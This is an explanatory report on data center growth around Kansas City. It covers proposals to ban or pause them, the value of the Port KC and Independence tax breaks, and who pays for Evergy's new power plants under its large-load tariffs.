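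Under a ban, unlike a short pause, Kansas City would give up the tax payments and construction work from every future data center, including any that it could have regulated well. Developers could still build in a neighboring city and draw power from the same utility, so Kansas City's residents might share some of the costs without getting any of the tax revenue. Justin Murray, an architect whose firm designs data centers, told the council in January that the zoning rules would not reduce demand and might send developers elsewhere. He has a commercial interest, but his point applies more strongly to a ban than to those rules.

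### How Kansas City could adopt a ban

The simplest way to ban data centers would be for the city council to pass an ordinance. Local governments in the United States can ban new data centers, stop existing ones from expanding or restrict them through zoning, according to *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Where a full ban is legally or politically impossible, the guide suggests approval rules that let officials reject any project that doesn't meet the city's goals. The guide's advice is general, and a Missouri court could still rule against a particular ban. Hudnall's column describes city officials as weighing their options. Lucas has publicly asked only for a pause, and the council's unanimous vote against one downtown tower is little evidence that it would ban data centers everywhere.

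If the council refuses, Watchdog wants a public vote. Voters in Ottawa and other Kansas cities approved bans on data center construction in November, according to a KSHB report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Hawley Help Against Downtown Kansas City Data Center* (2026). Watchdog's meeting at the Westport church took place less than two weeks later.

A Kansas law, K.S.A. 12-3013, lets residents propose a city ordinance by petition. If enough of them sign, the city has to adopt the ordinance as written or call an election, the attorney Quinn Hughes told O'Shea Becker in *Can Kansas voters block data centers*. Hughes represents people in Emporia who are petitioning for a ban. He also said there has to be a line between what voters can force a city to do and what its governing body can ignore, so a petition may end up in court even in Kansas.

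The Kansas law does not apply in Kansas City, Missouri. Residents there would have to use the city's charter, which also lets them propose ordinances by petition. They did this in 2019 to restore the name of The Paseo, a boulevard that the council had renamed after Martin Luther King Jr. Banning a type of building is legally harder than renaming a street because zoning changes normally require notice and a public hearing, and a developer could argue that a petition cannot skip those steps.

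In March, a Jackson County judge ruled that Independence residents could not force a vote on the Nebius tax breaks, KCUR reported. Independence based its defense on its own charter, so the ruling does not decide what Kansas City's charter allows. It also concerned one package of incentives, whereas Watchdog would propose a new citywide law. But the activists should probably expect a lawsuit if they get enough signatures.

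### Whether good rules would be enough

People who want a pause and people who want a ban share many complaints about the data centers already approved, but they disagree about whether better rules could make new ones acceptable.

In *Passing the smell test for data centers*, a column subtitled "Bargain, don't ban," Fiander (2026) groups hyperscale data centers with highways, landfills and airports. Planners call these locally unwanted land uses, which a region or country needs but people don't want near them. Fiander, himself a planner, points out that many opponents of data centers also use chatbots. On this view, a city should find out what harm a data center does to its neighbors and make the developer prevent it or pay for it.

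Kansas City could refuse data centers with less harm to itself than Fiander's comparison with a landfill implies. A city that refuses a landfill still has to send its trash somewhere, but Kansas City's residents could keep using chatbots even if every new data center were in another state. Other people would then have to live near the data centers. Fiander notes that unwanted projects tend to end up in poorer areas with less political influence, and a ban in a large city could push more of them there.

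Rules can address many of the activists' complaints, including noise, secrecy, lost taxes and higher power bills. They would do less to satisfy people who distrust the officials applying them or who object to AI itself. Hudnall describes the people at Watchdog's November meeting as uneasy about the technology as well as its footprint.

KC Data Center Watchdog would keep a data center campus out of Kansas City even if it were quiet and far from any homes, paid full property tax and supplied its own new clean power. Such a campus would meet the main conditions that the WEALTH Coalition has set, and Smith wants rules under which its developer would know in advance that it could build.

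## Do the tax breaks cost the public money?

The bonds behind Kansas City's data centers cost taxpayers nothing, because only the developers repay them. The tax breaks that come with the bonds can cost schools and local governments a lot of money if a company would have built anyway or accepted a smaller discount. Nobody can observe what a company would have done, so officials and critics use different comparisons, and their figures for the same project can differ by billions of dollars.

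### How a bond issue lowers a tax bill

Port KC makes these deals under Chapter 68 of Missouri law, while cities and counties use Chapter 100. A staff paper filed with Port KC's *Board of Commissioners Meeting Minutes* (2026) calls the arrangement a bond-financed sale-leaseback. It usually works like this:

1. The public body takes legal title to the property, which can include land, buildings and equipment.
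2. It issues revenue bonds up to an agreed maximum. The developer buys them, and that money pays for the project.
3. The public body leases the property back to the developer. The rent covers the payments due on the bonds, so it returns to the developer as the bonds' owner.
4. Public bodies don't pay tax on property they own, so the normal property tax bill disappears. The developer pays a PILOT instead, usually a much smaller sum.
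5. When the lease ends, the property becomes taxable again.

The developer is in effect lending money to itself, and the public ownership is mostly a formality. Port KC's staff cite a 1981 Missouri ruling that the state's wage rules for public works don't apply to these projects, because the developer hires the workers. In March 2026 the staff recommended that Port KC use contracts to require the wages set by those rules on data centers costing $3 million or more.

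The bond arrangement puts the property in public hands to take it off the tax rolls. In KSHB's *We need jobs, not promises*, Port KC's Jon Stephens described the bonds as "effectively a contractual promise" that a company will spend its own money as planned, but a company could make that promise in an ordinary contract.

### Why $10 billion in bonds is not a $10 billion tax break

A Port KC committee recommended up to $10 billion in bonds for Google's Project Mica. In April 2025, Ingram's reported in *Port KC Committee Votes on $10B Bonds for Google's Northland Data Center* (2025) that Port KC had approved "a $10 billion tax break," but $10 billion is the most spending the deal can cover. The tax break is the portion of the tax that Google will not have to pay on the property covered by the deal.

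The tax break in a Port KC deal can be much smaller than the bond total. For example, the agency approved $1.49 billion in bonds and a $149 million property tax break for the Country Club Plaza, a shopping district (Merchant, 2026, *Port KC approves property tax break for the Country Club Plaza redevelopment*). That tax break equaled 10% of the bonds, compared with about 4% to 14% for the three data center deals with known totals. If Mica fell in that range, its tax break would be worth between $400 million and $1.4 billion, though this is only a rough guide because the deals differ so much.

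The bond maximums are high partly because they cover decades of replacement servers. Port KC approved up to $25 billion over 35 years for Google's Hunt Midwest campus, while KCUR put the company's initial investment at perhaps $600 million. A developer can also use far less than the maximum.

Independence would not be liable for the Nebius bonds, according to KCUR's *Independence to vote on $6 billion tax break*. City officials said that Nebius would own the bonds and that they would not affect the city's credit rating. However, KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* quotes a Liberty official who said that some other cities back such bonds, and the article implies that Independence is one of them.

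### What each deal waives

Property tax in Missouri applies to real property, meaning land and buildings, and to personal property, which for a data center is mostly servers and other equipment. The equipment matters more because it costs much more than the buildings and because companies keep replacing it.

| Project | Maximum bonds | Land and buildings | Equipment | Estimated tax break | Forecast payments | Source |
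|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Plains | $103.8 billion | 100% off for 25 years per phase, with a PILOT | 100% off for five years | $8.2 billion over 37 years, including sales tax | $1.8 billion | Ingram's; KCUR |
| Project Mica | $10 billion | 75% off for 25 years | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Data Center Dynamics |
| Project Kestrel | $100 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | More than $110 million over the bond term | The Platte County Landmark |
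| Metrobloks in Liberty | $1.4 billion | Split unclear | Split unclear | $202.7 million over 25 years | Unclear | KCUR |
| Nebius in Independence | $150.6 billion | 14 cents per square foot for 12 years, rising to $1.04 in year 20 | 90% off for 20 years | $6.26 billion | $651.5 million | KCUR |

At Golden Plains, the developers pay the full tax on the undeveloped land plus a fixed sum equal to 25% of the first tax assessment on the finished buildings, so the discount on the buildings is closer to 75% than 100%. The equipment break accounts for $5.2 billion of the $8.2 billion. It lasts five years, and data centers replace their computer hardware about every five years, according to the Missouri Budget Project's *Data Centers Without Guardrails Can Cost State and Local Governments Billions* (2026). If each new purchase starts another five-year exemption, the company could pay almost no property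 tax on its servers while the plan lasts.

The main uncertainty about Mica is whether the 75% discount covers equipment. Data Center Dynamics describes an abatement on real property, while Higginbotham reports that it covers the campus's property taxes, without distinguishing real property from equipment. Stephens expected $9 billion of the $10 billion to go toward internal systems and upgrades, so most of the project would get the discount only if equipment is covered. If Google had to pay full tax on its servers, Mica would be a far better deal for the schools than the Independence deal.

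Kestrel's forecast payments are surprisingly low compared with Nebius's. Kestrel would pay $110 million over 35 years, or about $3 million a year, for a campus of up to 1.8 million square feet. Nebius would pay an average of more than $32 million a year for 2.1 million square feet. Kestrel's equipment may be almost entirely exempt, or Port KC may have assumed there would be much less of it, but the $110 million total isn't broken down, so the reason is unclear.

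In Liberty, Metrobloks also agreed to give $28 million over 25 years to a nonprofit, the Liberty Institute for Science and Ethics. That equals about 14% of the tax break, but it doesn't replace the revenue lost by the public bodies that normally receive property tax.

On the Kansas side, Beale's tax abatement in De Soto lasts only 10 years, and the city holds a separate hearing and vote on each phase, according to the City of De Soto's *Data Center Campus Project*. The council can therefore deny the abatement to a later phase if it is disappointed with the first.

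### The Nebius terms

Nebius has the best-documented deal, because the law firm Gilmore Bell prepared a detailed cost-benefit analysis for Independence. According to the figures KCUR reports from that analysis, over 20 years Nebius would spend $6.6 billion on buildings and pay $11.5 million in payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs) on them. It would also spend about $144 billion on equipment and pay $640 million in PILOTs on it.

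The 90% in the headlines is the discount on equipment alone. Full tax on the whole project would be $6.9 billion. The $640 million is 10% of the full tax on equipment, so equipment accounts for about $6.4 billion. That leaves roughly $500 million for land and buildings, on which Nebius would get a discount of about 98%.

The Independence and Fort Osage school districts would receive about 81% of the payments, or $526 million. The city government would get less than $3 million, including a surtax, but it expects up to $30 million a year from the data center's use of city utilities once the campus is complete. The council was therefore waiving tax that would mostly have gone to other public bodies, while the abatement didn't reduce the city's main source of revenue from the project. The Independence school board supported the deal anyway because it expected nearly half a billion dollars.

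The contract gives the public some protection. If Nebius halts construction for 90 consecutive days or closes for 180, it must pay the full tax. It must also invest at least $11.9 billion in equipment by September 30, 2030, or its PILOTs rise in proportion to the shortfall. But the plan's forecast is about $36 billion by the end of that year, so Nebius could buy a third as much as planned without a penalty, and the schools would then receive far less than forecast.

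Some residents wanted a smaller discount, such as the 75% Google got for Mica. David Martin, an attorney advising the city, told the council that Nebius would pay about 3.5% more than it would under Google's terms, because Google's abatement lasts longer. His comparison probably counts the five years after Nebius's abatement ends, since paying 10% of a tax bill for 20 years costs less than paying 25% for 25. If the full tax bill were the same every year, Nebius would pay 10% for 20 years and 100% for five, which equals seven years of full tax. Under Google's terms, it would pay 6.25 years' worth. Martin's claim therefore seems to depend on Nebius still running a fully equipped data center after 2046 and not winning another abatement.

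### The state sales tax exemptions

Missouri's 2015 sales tax exemption comes on top of any local deal. It covers all state and local sales tax on a data center's construction materials, computers, electricity and other utilities for up to 15 years. To qualify, a new data center needs at least $25 million of investment and 10 jobs paying 150% of the county's average wage. An expansion needs only $5 million and five jobs, but its exemption lasts no more than 10 years.

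According to the Missouri Budget Project, the state estimated when the program began that it would lose a little over $1 million in revenue and that local governments would lose about $970,000. That estimate assumed one company investing at most $25 million. Mica alone could involve 400 times that amount. Each percentage point of sales tax on $9 billion of equipment would come to $90 million.

The cost is hard to find. KSHB reported that Missouri keeps the exemptions confidential, and News From The States reported that it is one of 14 states that don't disclose what they lose to data center tax breaks. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch has traced about $77 million in breaks, a large share of it for the payments company Mastercard, according to Hoodline's summary of the newspaper's reporting (2026). The full cost is probably higher.

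*Data center tax breaks will cost Missouri schools $2.3 billion* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a much larger estimate from a watchdog group, which expects the state's public schools to miss out on at least that much over 20 years. This figure is hard to reconcile with the Nebius analysis. If the schools' share of the waived tax is the same as their share of the PILOTs, the Nebius deal alone would cost them about $5 billion compared with full taxation. The statewide estimate must leave out much of that deal or measure its cost differently.

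Kansas exempts equipment such as servers, cooling systems, backup generators, cabling and software from sales tax, according to the Kansas Department of Commerce's *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Program Guidelines* (2025). It is unclear how much revenue Kansas expects to lose over the 20 years. The largest projects take years to build, so the first annual figures could be a poor guide to the total loss.

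Other states have badly underestimated the cost of their data center tax breaks. Virginia lost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times its initial annual projections, and Texas lost more than $1 billion after predicting $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government. Ohio lost almost $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026). Virginia is the world's largest data center market, so Missouri and Kansas may never lose as much. But Missouri's original estimate predates hyperscale construction there, so it is probably even more outdated than these states' projections were.

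### Golden Plains against three baselines

The Golden Plains forecast from 2021 can make the same deal look like a huge loss or a huge gain.

| What would have happened without the deal | Tax without the deal | Payments with the deal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same campus, paying full tax | $8 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 billion | Loss of $6 billion to $8 billion |
| Farmland, as before | About $740,000 | $1.8 billion | Gain of nearly $1.8 billion |
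| The campus goes elsewhere | Depends on what replaces it | $1.8 billion | Gain of up to $1.8 billion |

The first row is a range because it is unclear whether the $8.2 billion incentive total already subtracts the PILOTs. The second row multiplies the $20,000 a year that the land was producing by 37 years.

The second and third rows give the same answer only if the land stays farmland. The site is beside a highway interchange in a growing part of the city, so someone might well have built houses or warehouses there over 37 years. Their owners would have paid tax, though houses would also have brought children to educate. The result also depends on where Meta would otherwise have built the campus. The Kansas City area would still have received some payments if Meta had chosen Liberty, but would have lost them all if it had chosen somewhere like Omaha.

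Recruiters compare a data center's tax payments with what the land paid as farmland. This accurately measures the change in revenue but doesn't show whether the discount was necessary. Critics often compare the payments with the full tax bill, a comparison that is fair only if the company would have come without any discount.

So far, the payments have been lower than forecast. Meta paid the Smithville School District $86,839 in 2024, compared with an original forecast of more than $1 million a year, according to *Kansas City's Data Center Boom* by the Show-Me Institute, a Missouri think tank that favors free markets. The data center didn't open until August 2025, so the 2024 payment shows that the money came late, and later payments could still be much larger. The institute attributes part of the delay to construction and city permits. Even $86,839 was more than four times what the whole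 site used to pay all public bodies combined.

The $1.8 billion figure was also based on a full campus, and Meta's original plan would have filled less than a fifth of it. If nothing else gets built and payments shrink in proportion, the total would be below $360 million. The tax break would shrink too, so the terms would not necessarily be worse, but schools cannot count on the original figure.

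### Whether the companies would have come anyway

Development agencies justify incentives with what KCUR calls a "but-for" argument, that a project would not be possible but for the tax break. For deals this generous, the argument has to be very likely true. The Golden Plains payments are around a fifth of the full tax, so if the chance that the same campus would have come and paid full tax was more than about one in five, the public could have expected more property tax by refusing the abatement. For Nebius, the threshold is only about 9%, or roughly 17% counting the $30 million a year in utility revenue that the city would also lose if the project left.

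Nebius argued most directly that it needed the tax break. Its attorney, Mark Coulter, told the Independence council that without it the project was unlikely to go ahead at the same scale, or perhaps at all. The company said that it borrows heavily against future earnings and cannot finance its taxes. It also argued that the tax code was not written for so much expensive property in one place. That second argument has some merit, because a data center pays tax on billions of dollars of equipment that soon needs replacing. But Nebius had an obvious interest in claiming it needed the break, and a smaller project paying full tax might have brought in more money than the larger one with a 90% discount.

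Beale's withdrawal from Gardner is better evidence because the company left, though it had De Soto as an alternative. A single case also can't separate the effect of the tax break from whatever else Beale disliked about Gardner.

Several other facts suggest that taxes are not usually the deciding factor. Google bought its Hunt Midwest land in 2019 and 2021 and reportedly acquired the Mica site in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. Port KC didn't approve Mica's tax break until 2025. Google may have expected one when it bought the land, but it was willing to risk not getting it. The data center company QTS had planned to build on the Mica site before Google, but pulled out because of the long wait for power, which a tax break would not have shortened. In Platte County EDC's *Meta Data Center Opens; Represents $1B Investment in Missouri* (2025), Meta said it chose Kansas City for its infrastructure,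 electrical grid, workers and community partners. This is weaker evidence, since a company has little reason to advertise its tax break in a press release.

Google has also accepted less generous terms on buildings elsewhere in Missouri. It would pay full tax on about $13.4 billion of land and buildings under its proposed deal in Montgomery County, west of St. Louis, according to KMIZ's *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026). The county would waive 70% of the tax on equipment for 25 years, saving Google an estimated $1.62 billion to $2.19 billion. A nearby Amazon data center would pay full tax on its equipment at first, then 5% for a decade and 25% after that.

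Google would still save more than a billion dollars under the Montgomery County terms, so they don't show that it would build with no abatement. But they suggest that Port KC could have asked for more than 25% of the tax on Mica's buildings. They also make the 90% equipment discount in Independence look high, although Google has much more money than Nebius and may need less help.

The Country Club Plaza deal is another sign that first requests are negotiable. In December 2025, KCUR reported on a proposed break worth about $309 million for the Plaza's owner. Eight months later, Port KC approved one worth less than half as much, Merchant reported. The terms may have changed in other ways, and a shopping district, unlike a planned data center, can't move to another state. Still, the first proposal would have cost the public about $160 million more.

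Research suggests that data centers would be built without tax breaks, but the evidence is thin. A Georgia analysis concluded that most of the data centers receiving $474 million in breaks would have been built anyway, according to a social media post by the political outlet Raw America (2026). The post is weak evidence because it doesn't explain the analysis's method. The Missouri Budget Project also thinks that technology giants would keep building without subsidies, because they need data centers to make money. That is probably right for the country as a whole, but they might not build in Missouri, since a company could easily choose between two suitable sites based on a billion-dollar tax difference.

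This competition gives developers much of their bargaining power. KCUR reported that Port KC observes a truce in which Missouri and Kansas agreed not to use subsidies to poach companies across the state line. A similar agreement covering new data centers would make it harder for developers to play the two sides of the metro area against each other, though they could still threaten to go to Iowa or Nebraska.

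Avery Frank, a policy analyst at the Show-Me Institute, told KMIZ that tax revenue is the main benefit a data center can bring, because it brings few jobs, tourists or other businesses. A community that gives most of that revenue away therefore has little reason to want the project. Frank prefers to judge projects case by case rather than refuse every incentive, but by his argument a large tax break is harder to justify for a data center than for a factory with thousands of workers.

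### Fricker's objections and Port KC's answers

Scott Fricker, Platte County's presiding commissioner, objected to Kestrel in October 2025. He said it gave "massive property and sales tax subsidies" to one of the world's richest corporations at the expense of residents, small businesses and essential services, The Platte County Citizen reported. He wanted Port KC to restructure the deal to benefit the whole county, and he called on the state legislature to reform the agency. He also feared higher utility rates.

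Port KC does not seem to have answered Fricker's statement point by point, but Stephens had already responded to similar criticism by telling Axios that Kestrel involved no public money. His response addresses a fear that taxpayers could end up with the debt, whereas Fricker was objecting to the taxes that the developer would not pay.

Stephens answered that complaint more directly when critics raised it about Mica, telling KSHB that the project would still bring "millions of new dollars for our schools" despite all the talk about the discount. He also said that Kansas City's data centers were still new and that the payments would grow as more of them opened. For Kestrel, the $110 million forecast supports him if the alternative was an empty site that paid $1,400 a year. But the site is in an industrial park meant for logistics and manufacturing, so it might not have stayed empty for 35 years.

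Fricker has a stronger argument about who loses the revenue. Kansas City chartered Port KC, but the agency can waive taxes that would have gone to the county and to school, library and ambulance districts. Montgomery County proposes to avoid part of this problem by having Google pay the full tax owed to the county's ambulance district and the New Florence fire district. Google has also committed $5 million a year to the port authority, two small cities and two school districts once the data center is complete. Port KC could have asked for similar terms and still kept part of the project's tax break.

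Some critics also think developers go to Port KC to avoid a political fight over incentives at City Hall. Stephens rejected this, KCUR reported. The city council still considers tax breaks of its own. It was due to vote at the end of October 2026 on one worth more than $20 million for a data center company, according to a Fox 4 report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *KC Scare* (2026). It is unclear whether the council approved it.

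## Who pays for the power and water?

Data centers pay for much of the power equipment they need, and Evergy's contracts with the largest ones are fairly strict. Other customers still carry some of the risk, mostly because Evergy is building power plants that will probably outlast those contracts. Household bills could end up higher or lower, depending on whether data centers pay more over the years than they cost to supply.

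### How much power developers want

Evergy has more than 200 data center applications, but by August 2026 it had signed only five data center contracts under its large-load tariffs. It does not seem to have published the applications' total megawatts. The closest measure is the list of large customers that Evergy (2026) described to investors that month, which also includes other big users such as Panasonic's battery plant.

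| Stage | Demand at full size | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operating or under contract | 3 gigawatts | The five data center contracts account for 2.5 gigawatts |
| Expansions at or beside existing customers' sites | 2 to 2.5 gigawatts | Evergy is working out how to supply them |
| New customers in advanced talks | 1 to 2 gigawatts | Customers have land or land rights and signed letters of agreement |
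| Everyone else | Well over 10 gigawatts | Evergy has not agreed to supply them |

The list adds up to at least 16 gigawatts. Evergy's whole system peaks at about 11 gigawatts, according to the investment site SentiSense's *Evergy Posts Strong Q1 Earnings, Lands New Customer and Reaffirms 2026 Guidance* (2026). The customers already operating or under contract would use more than a quarter of that peak at full size. Supplying everyone on the list would require a system more than twice the size of Evergy's current one.

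Most of the applications will probably never lead to buildings, since developers compare several sites. Evergy leaves most applicants out of its forecasts. According to its *Notice of Stakeholder Presentation* (2026), filed with Missouri regulators in June, Evergy counts only large customers that have recently started taking power, have signed a contract, or have finished a regional grid study and expect to sign within three to six months.

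Eight customers met that test in Missouri. Three are served by Evergy Missouri Metro, the company's Kansas City utility, and together would peak at about 900 megawatts. The other five are served by Evergy Missouri West, which covers other communities in western Missouri, and would peak at about 800. The 50 planned data centers that Higginbotham and Sergent counted would add about 7,000 megawatts statewide, compared with about 1,700 for these eight customers. Other utilities would supply some of the 50, but the difference is still large.

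A developer that applies now may also wait years for power. Evergy expects a new gas plant to take five to seven years, largely because manufacturers have a backlog of turbines. When it modeled adding still more large customers in Missouri, it assumed they would start in 2032, with 500 megawatts in the first year. Customers that wanted power sooner would need extra solar panels and batteries, or capacity that Evergy bought from other companies. QTS had already given up on the Mica site because of the wait.

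Even the few large customers that Evergy includes in its forecast account for most of its expected growth. With them, Missouri West's peak demand would rise by 7.4% a year over five years, or about 43% in total. Without them, it would rise by 0.45% a year, or about 2% in total. Missouri Metro's peak demand would rise by 4.1% a year with the large customers and 0.75% without them. Ordinary growth in demand from homes and businesses would require little new generation over that period, although Evergy would still have to replace old plants.

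### How a data center can raise or lower other bills

A utility has fixed costs, such as power plants, lines and offices, that stay much the same when it sells slightly more or less power. A new customer that helps pay those costs leaves less for everyone else to cover. Parker (2026) reported in *Evergy says data centers could help hold down electricity rates* that Jason Klindt, an Evergy executive, made this argument to county commissioners in Riley County, Kansas, in October.

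The argument works well when the utility has spare capacity. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on equipment for 1,000 megawatts of demand, so its customers pay an average of $100,000 per megawatt. A new 100-megawatt data center pays $120,000 per megawatt, or $12 million a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the other customers' share falls to $88 million.

Now suppose the utility needs a new plant and a new line that together cost $15 million a year. The data center still pays $12 million, so the other customers have to pay another $3 million, even though the data center pays a higher price than anyone else. These numbers are invented, but they show that a premium price alone does not protect other customers, because their bills also depend on the cost of the equipment the utility would not otherwise have bought.

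Evergy is in the second situation. It plans to add more than five gigawatts of generation across Kansas and Missouri through 2032, including about 3.9 gigawatts of gas, nearly 800 megawatts of solar and 450 megawatts of batteries. In August it added about $1 billion to a five-year investment plan of $21.6 billion, to pay for generation that its signed customers need. In November it proposed a $4.5 billion power plant near St. Joseph to supply more power to the Kansas City area (Ledonne, 2026, *Kansas Citians speak out on Evergy's proposed power plant*).

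Large customers under the new tariffs pay a demand rate about 15% to 20% above the standard industrial rate, according to Evergy's *All of the Above* (2026), an April slide presentation. The standard rate partly reflects plants that Evergy built years ago, when construction was cheaper. If capacity from a new plant costs much more than 20% above the average cost reflected in that rate, the premium alone will not cover the difference. Evergy reports significant cost increases for projects in development but withholds its estimates for new plants from the public version of its resource plan, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the premium is enough.

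Evergy also benefits from building. Regulators let a utility earn a return on the money it invests in plants and lines, so its profits usually grow as its system does. The company told investors it expects adjusted earnings per share to grow more than 8% a year from 2028 through 2030. Its forecast that data centers will hold down bills could still be right, but the company has a strong financial interest in making that forecast.

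Data centers are also affecting which old power plants stay open. Since its 2025 plan, Evergy has postponed plant retirements by five years or more, and for Missouri West it kept coal plants open longer to serve growth in large customers. Keeping to the 2025 retirement dates would have cost Missouri West about $128 million more over the 20-year plan, an increase of roughly half a percent. The delays support the activists' complaint that data centers prolong the use of fossil fuels, and Evergy's own estimate suggests that the extra pollution could have been avoided fairly cheaply.

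### What the large-load tariffs require

Kansas approved its tariff on November 6, 2025, and Missouri followed a week later. Both cover customers that expect to need at least 75 megawatts. The main terms are nearly identical, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves large load rate plan with consumer protections* (2025) and the Missouri Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Evergy Large Load Power Service Plan with Customer Protections* (2025).

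A customer can take up to five years to build up its demand before the 12-year minimum term starts. It must pay for at least 80% of its reserved power each month and provide collateral equal to two years of minimum bills. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum bills for the rest of the contract. In Missouri, it owes at least 12 months' worth, plus a penalty of twice the minimum bill per month if it gives less than 36 months' notice.

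Without these terms, a developer could reserve 500 megawatts, let Evergy build the equipment to supply it, and then use only 100 because demand for AI computing had fallen or its chips had become more efficient. Other customers would then have to pay for the idle equipment.

The developer also pays directly for equipment that only its own site needs, such as a substation. Evergy may have to buy capacity from elsewhere until new plants are ready. A July 2026 revision of the Missouri West tariff, in Evergy's *Large Load Power Service* (2026), makes the data center pay the full cost of this interim capacity. A rider in the Missouri tariff also adds a charge if an economic development discount would bring a data center's bill below the normal base price.

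### A 100-megawatt customer that uses 50

Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 50. Its minimum bill is based on 80% of the reservation, or 80,000 kilowatts. Evergy's *Large Load Power Service* (2025), the tariff for the company's Kansas Central utility, sets a fixed customer charge of $386.67 a month and a grid charge of $0.248 per kilowatt for a customer connected at a substation. The demand charge, which pays for generating capacity, is much larger. The $10 per kilowatt used for it in the table is an illustrative figure, not Evergy's price. Applying the 80% minimum to the grid charge is also an assumption.

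| Monthly charge | Billed on 50 megawatts used | Billed on the 80-megawatt minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Customer charge | $387 | $387 |
| Grid charge | $12,400 | $19,840 |
| Demand charge at an assumed $10 per kilowatt | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Total before energy | $512,787 | $820,227 |

The minimum adds about $307,000 a month, so the data center pays 60% more than it would if Evergy billed it only for what it used. Evergy charges for energy separately, and only for what the data center consumes.

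Suppose the data center closes with seven years left on the contract. It would owe 84 minimum bills, or about $69 million, and Evergy would hold collateral worth 24 of them, or about $20 million. A company like Google could easily pay the remaining $49 million, but a bankrupt developer might pay very little of it. Evergy would then have to find another customer for the power or ask regulators to let it charge its other customers.

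In the same example, Evergy has to be ready to supply all 100 megawatts, but the customer can pay for as few as 80. At a rate 15% to 20% above the standard one, a customer paying for 80 megawatts would pay 92% to 96% of what an ordinary industrial customer would pay in demand charges for the full 100. The shortfall is small, provided the standard rate is enough to pay for new plants.

### Costs the tariffs don't fully cover

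The tariffs are weakest on costs that Evergy cannot attribute to a single customer. The Kansas commission announced that developers must pay for upgrades needed "solely" to serve them. Wider transmission upgrades are handled by the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. Federal rules require it to divide those costs roughly according to who benefits. A high-voltage line that a data center made necessary may also improve reliability for homes, so households could end up paying part of its cost.

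Power plants raise a similar problem because they serve all of Evergy's customers. A gas plant typically runs for 30 years or more, while Evergy's signed contracts secure minimum payments for 16 to 17 years. Missouri's contracts renew automatically for five years at a time, but a customer can leave by giving three years' notice. Evergy's resource plan assumes that large customers' demand will peak by 2032 and stay at that level until the end of the 20-year planning period. If some of them leave when their contracts end, other customers may have to pay for the plants' remaining years.

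Smaller data centers avoid the special terms of Evergy's large-load tariffs. A 70-megawatt data center, for example, could take service under an ordinary industrial tariff without the 12-year commitment, even though Little Rock calls a site hyperscale at 50 megawatts. Customers outside the large-load tariffs, including Panasonic and some smaller data centers, account for about 500 megawatts of Evergy's 3 gigawatts of operating and signed demand.

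Regulators set electricity prices in occasional rate cases. Between cases, a utility generally keeps much of the extra profit from selling more power, so households benefit only once regulators count the new revenue in the next case. In the second quarter of 2026, a large data center that had opened in March and the growing Panasonic plant together added about four cents to Evergy's earnings per share, or roughly $9 million based on the total earnings the company reported.

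### Who supported the tariffs and who didn't

The Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board, which represents households and small businesses, joined the unanimous settlement on the Kansas tariff, as did the commission's staff, the Sierra Club, Google and several school districts. Evergy and its future customers wanted a deal, so the board's support is better evidence that the protections are reasonable.

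Missouri's settlement was not unanimous. The commission named Evergy, Google, an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, and two environmental organizations among the signatories. It did not name its own staff or the Office of the Public Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers. The staff had made its own estimate of the cost of serving a large-load customer and set out its "primary concerns" about Evergy's plan in the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Staff Recommendation* (2025), filed that July.

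After the commission approved the settlement anyway, the Office of the Public Counsel's *Motion for Reconsideration or, in the Alternative, Application for Rehearing* called the decision "unlawful, unjust, and unreasonable." The wording is less dramatic than it sounds, because Missouri law requires anyone requesting a rehearing to explain why an order is unlawful, unjust or unreasonable. The request did not stop the tariff from taking effect. Evergy (2026) lists the large-load schedule among its Missouri West tariffs as of March 9.

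The length of the contracts and the 80% minimum probably don't explain why customer advocates supported one settlement and not the other, because the two states' contract terms are so similar. The staff made its own cost estimate, which suggests that prices were at least part of the disagreement in Missouri. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 4, forbids passing unjust or unreasonable costs from large-load customers to others. The commission decides which costs are unjust, so the Public Counsel can raise the question again in each rate case.

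### What is raising bills now

The latest of those cases began on November 3, 2026, when Evergy Missouri West asked to raise prices. A typical household using 1,005 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $17.25 more a month, or $207 a year, according to *Missouri's second-biggest energy company wants to raise bills* (Higham and Gibbs, 2026). Prices won't change until the commission decides, after an 11-month review.

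Evergy attributes the increase to new power plants, grid improvements and higher operating costs. The plants include two solar farms due to open in spring 2027 and gas plants totaling 1,065 megawatts, due in 2029, 2030 and 2032. Customers would start paying toward some of the gas plants years before those plants produced power. If data centers canceled in the meantime, customers would already have paid for part of the expansion.

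Evergy says payments from two large data centers reduce the rate increase it is requesting for Missouri West by $61 million a year. That saving would average about $15 a month for each of Missouri West's more than 340,000 customers. Households would save less than the average because businesses use more power and would receive more of the savings.

Those figures are an incomplete comparison, because they subtract the data centers' payments from the cost of plants that the data centers may have made necessary. The gas plants in the request would supply 1,065 megawatts. The large customers in Missouri West's forecast would need about 800 megawatts, and everyone else's peak demand would barely grow. Evergy probably wouldn't be building as much gas generation for Missouri West without those large customers.

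But data centers are not the only reason for the plants. Missouri West has relied heavily on power from the regional market, and Evergy's chief executive, David Campbell, told investors that it needed new plants of its own. He said the reliance on market power was partly why Missouri West's customers had some of the lowest rates in the country. Those customers would probably have had to pay for some new generation even without data centers. Evergy's 2025 plan does not help separate the two causes, because its forecast already included large customers. It showed Missouri West's peak demand growing by 3.2% a year with them and 0.4% without them.

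Evergy could test whether households benefit by publishing two versions of the Missouri West plan, one with the large customers and one without, and the household bill under each. Regulators could then compare the extra cost of the plants with the $61 million. Without that comparison, the rate case shows that data centers are bringing in substantial revenue, but it doesn't show that households are better off.

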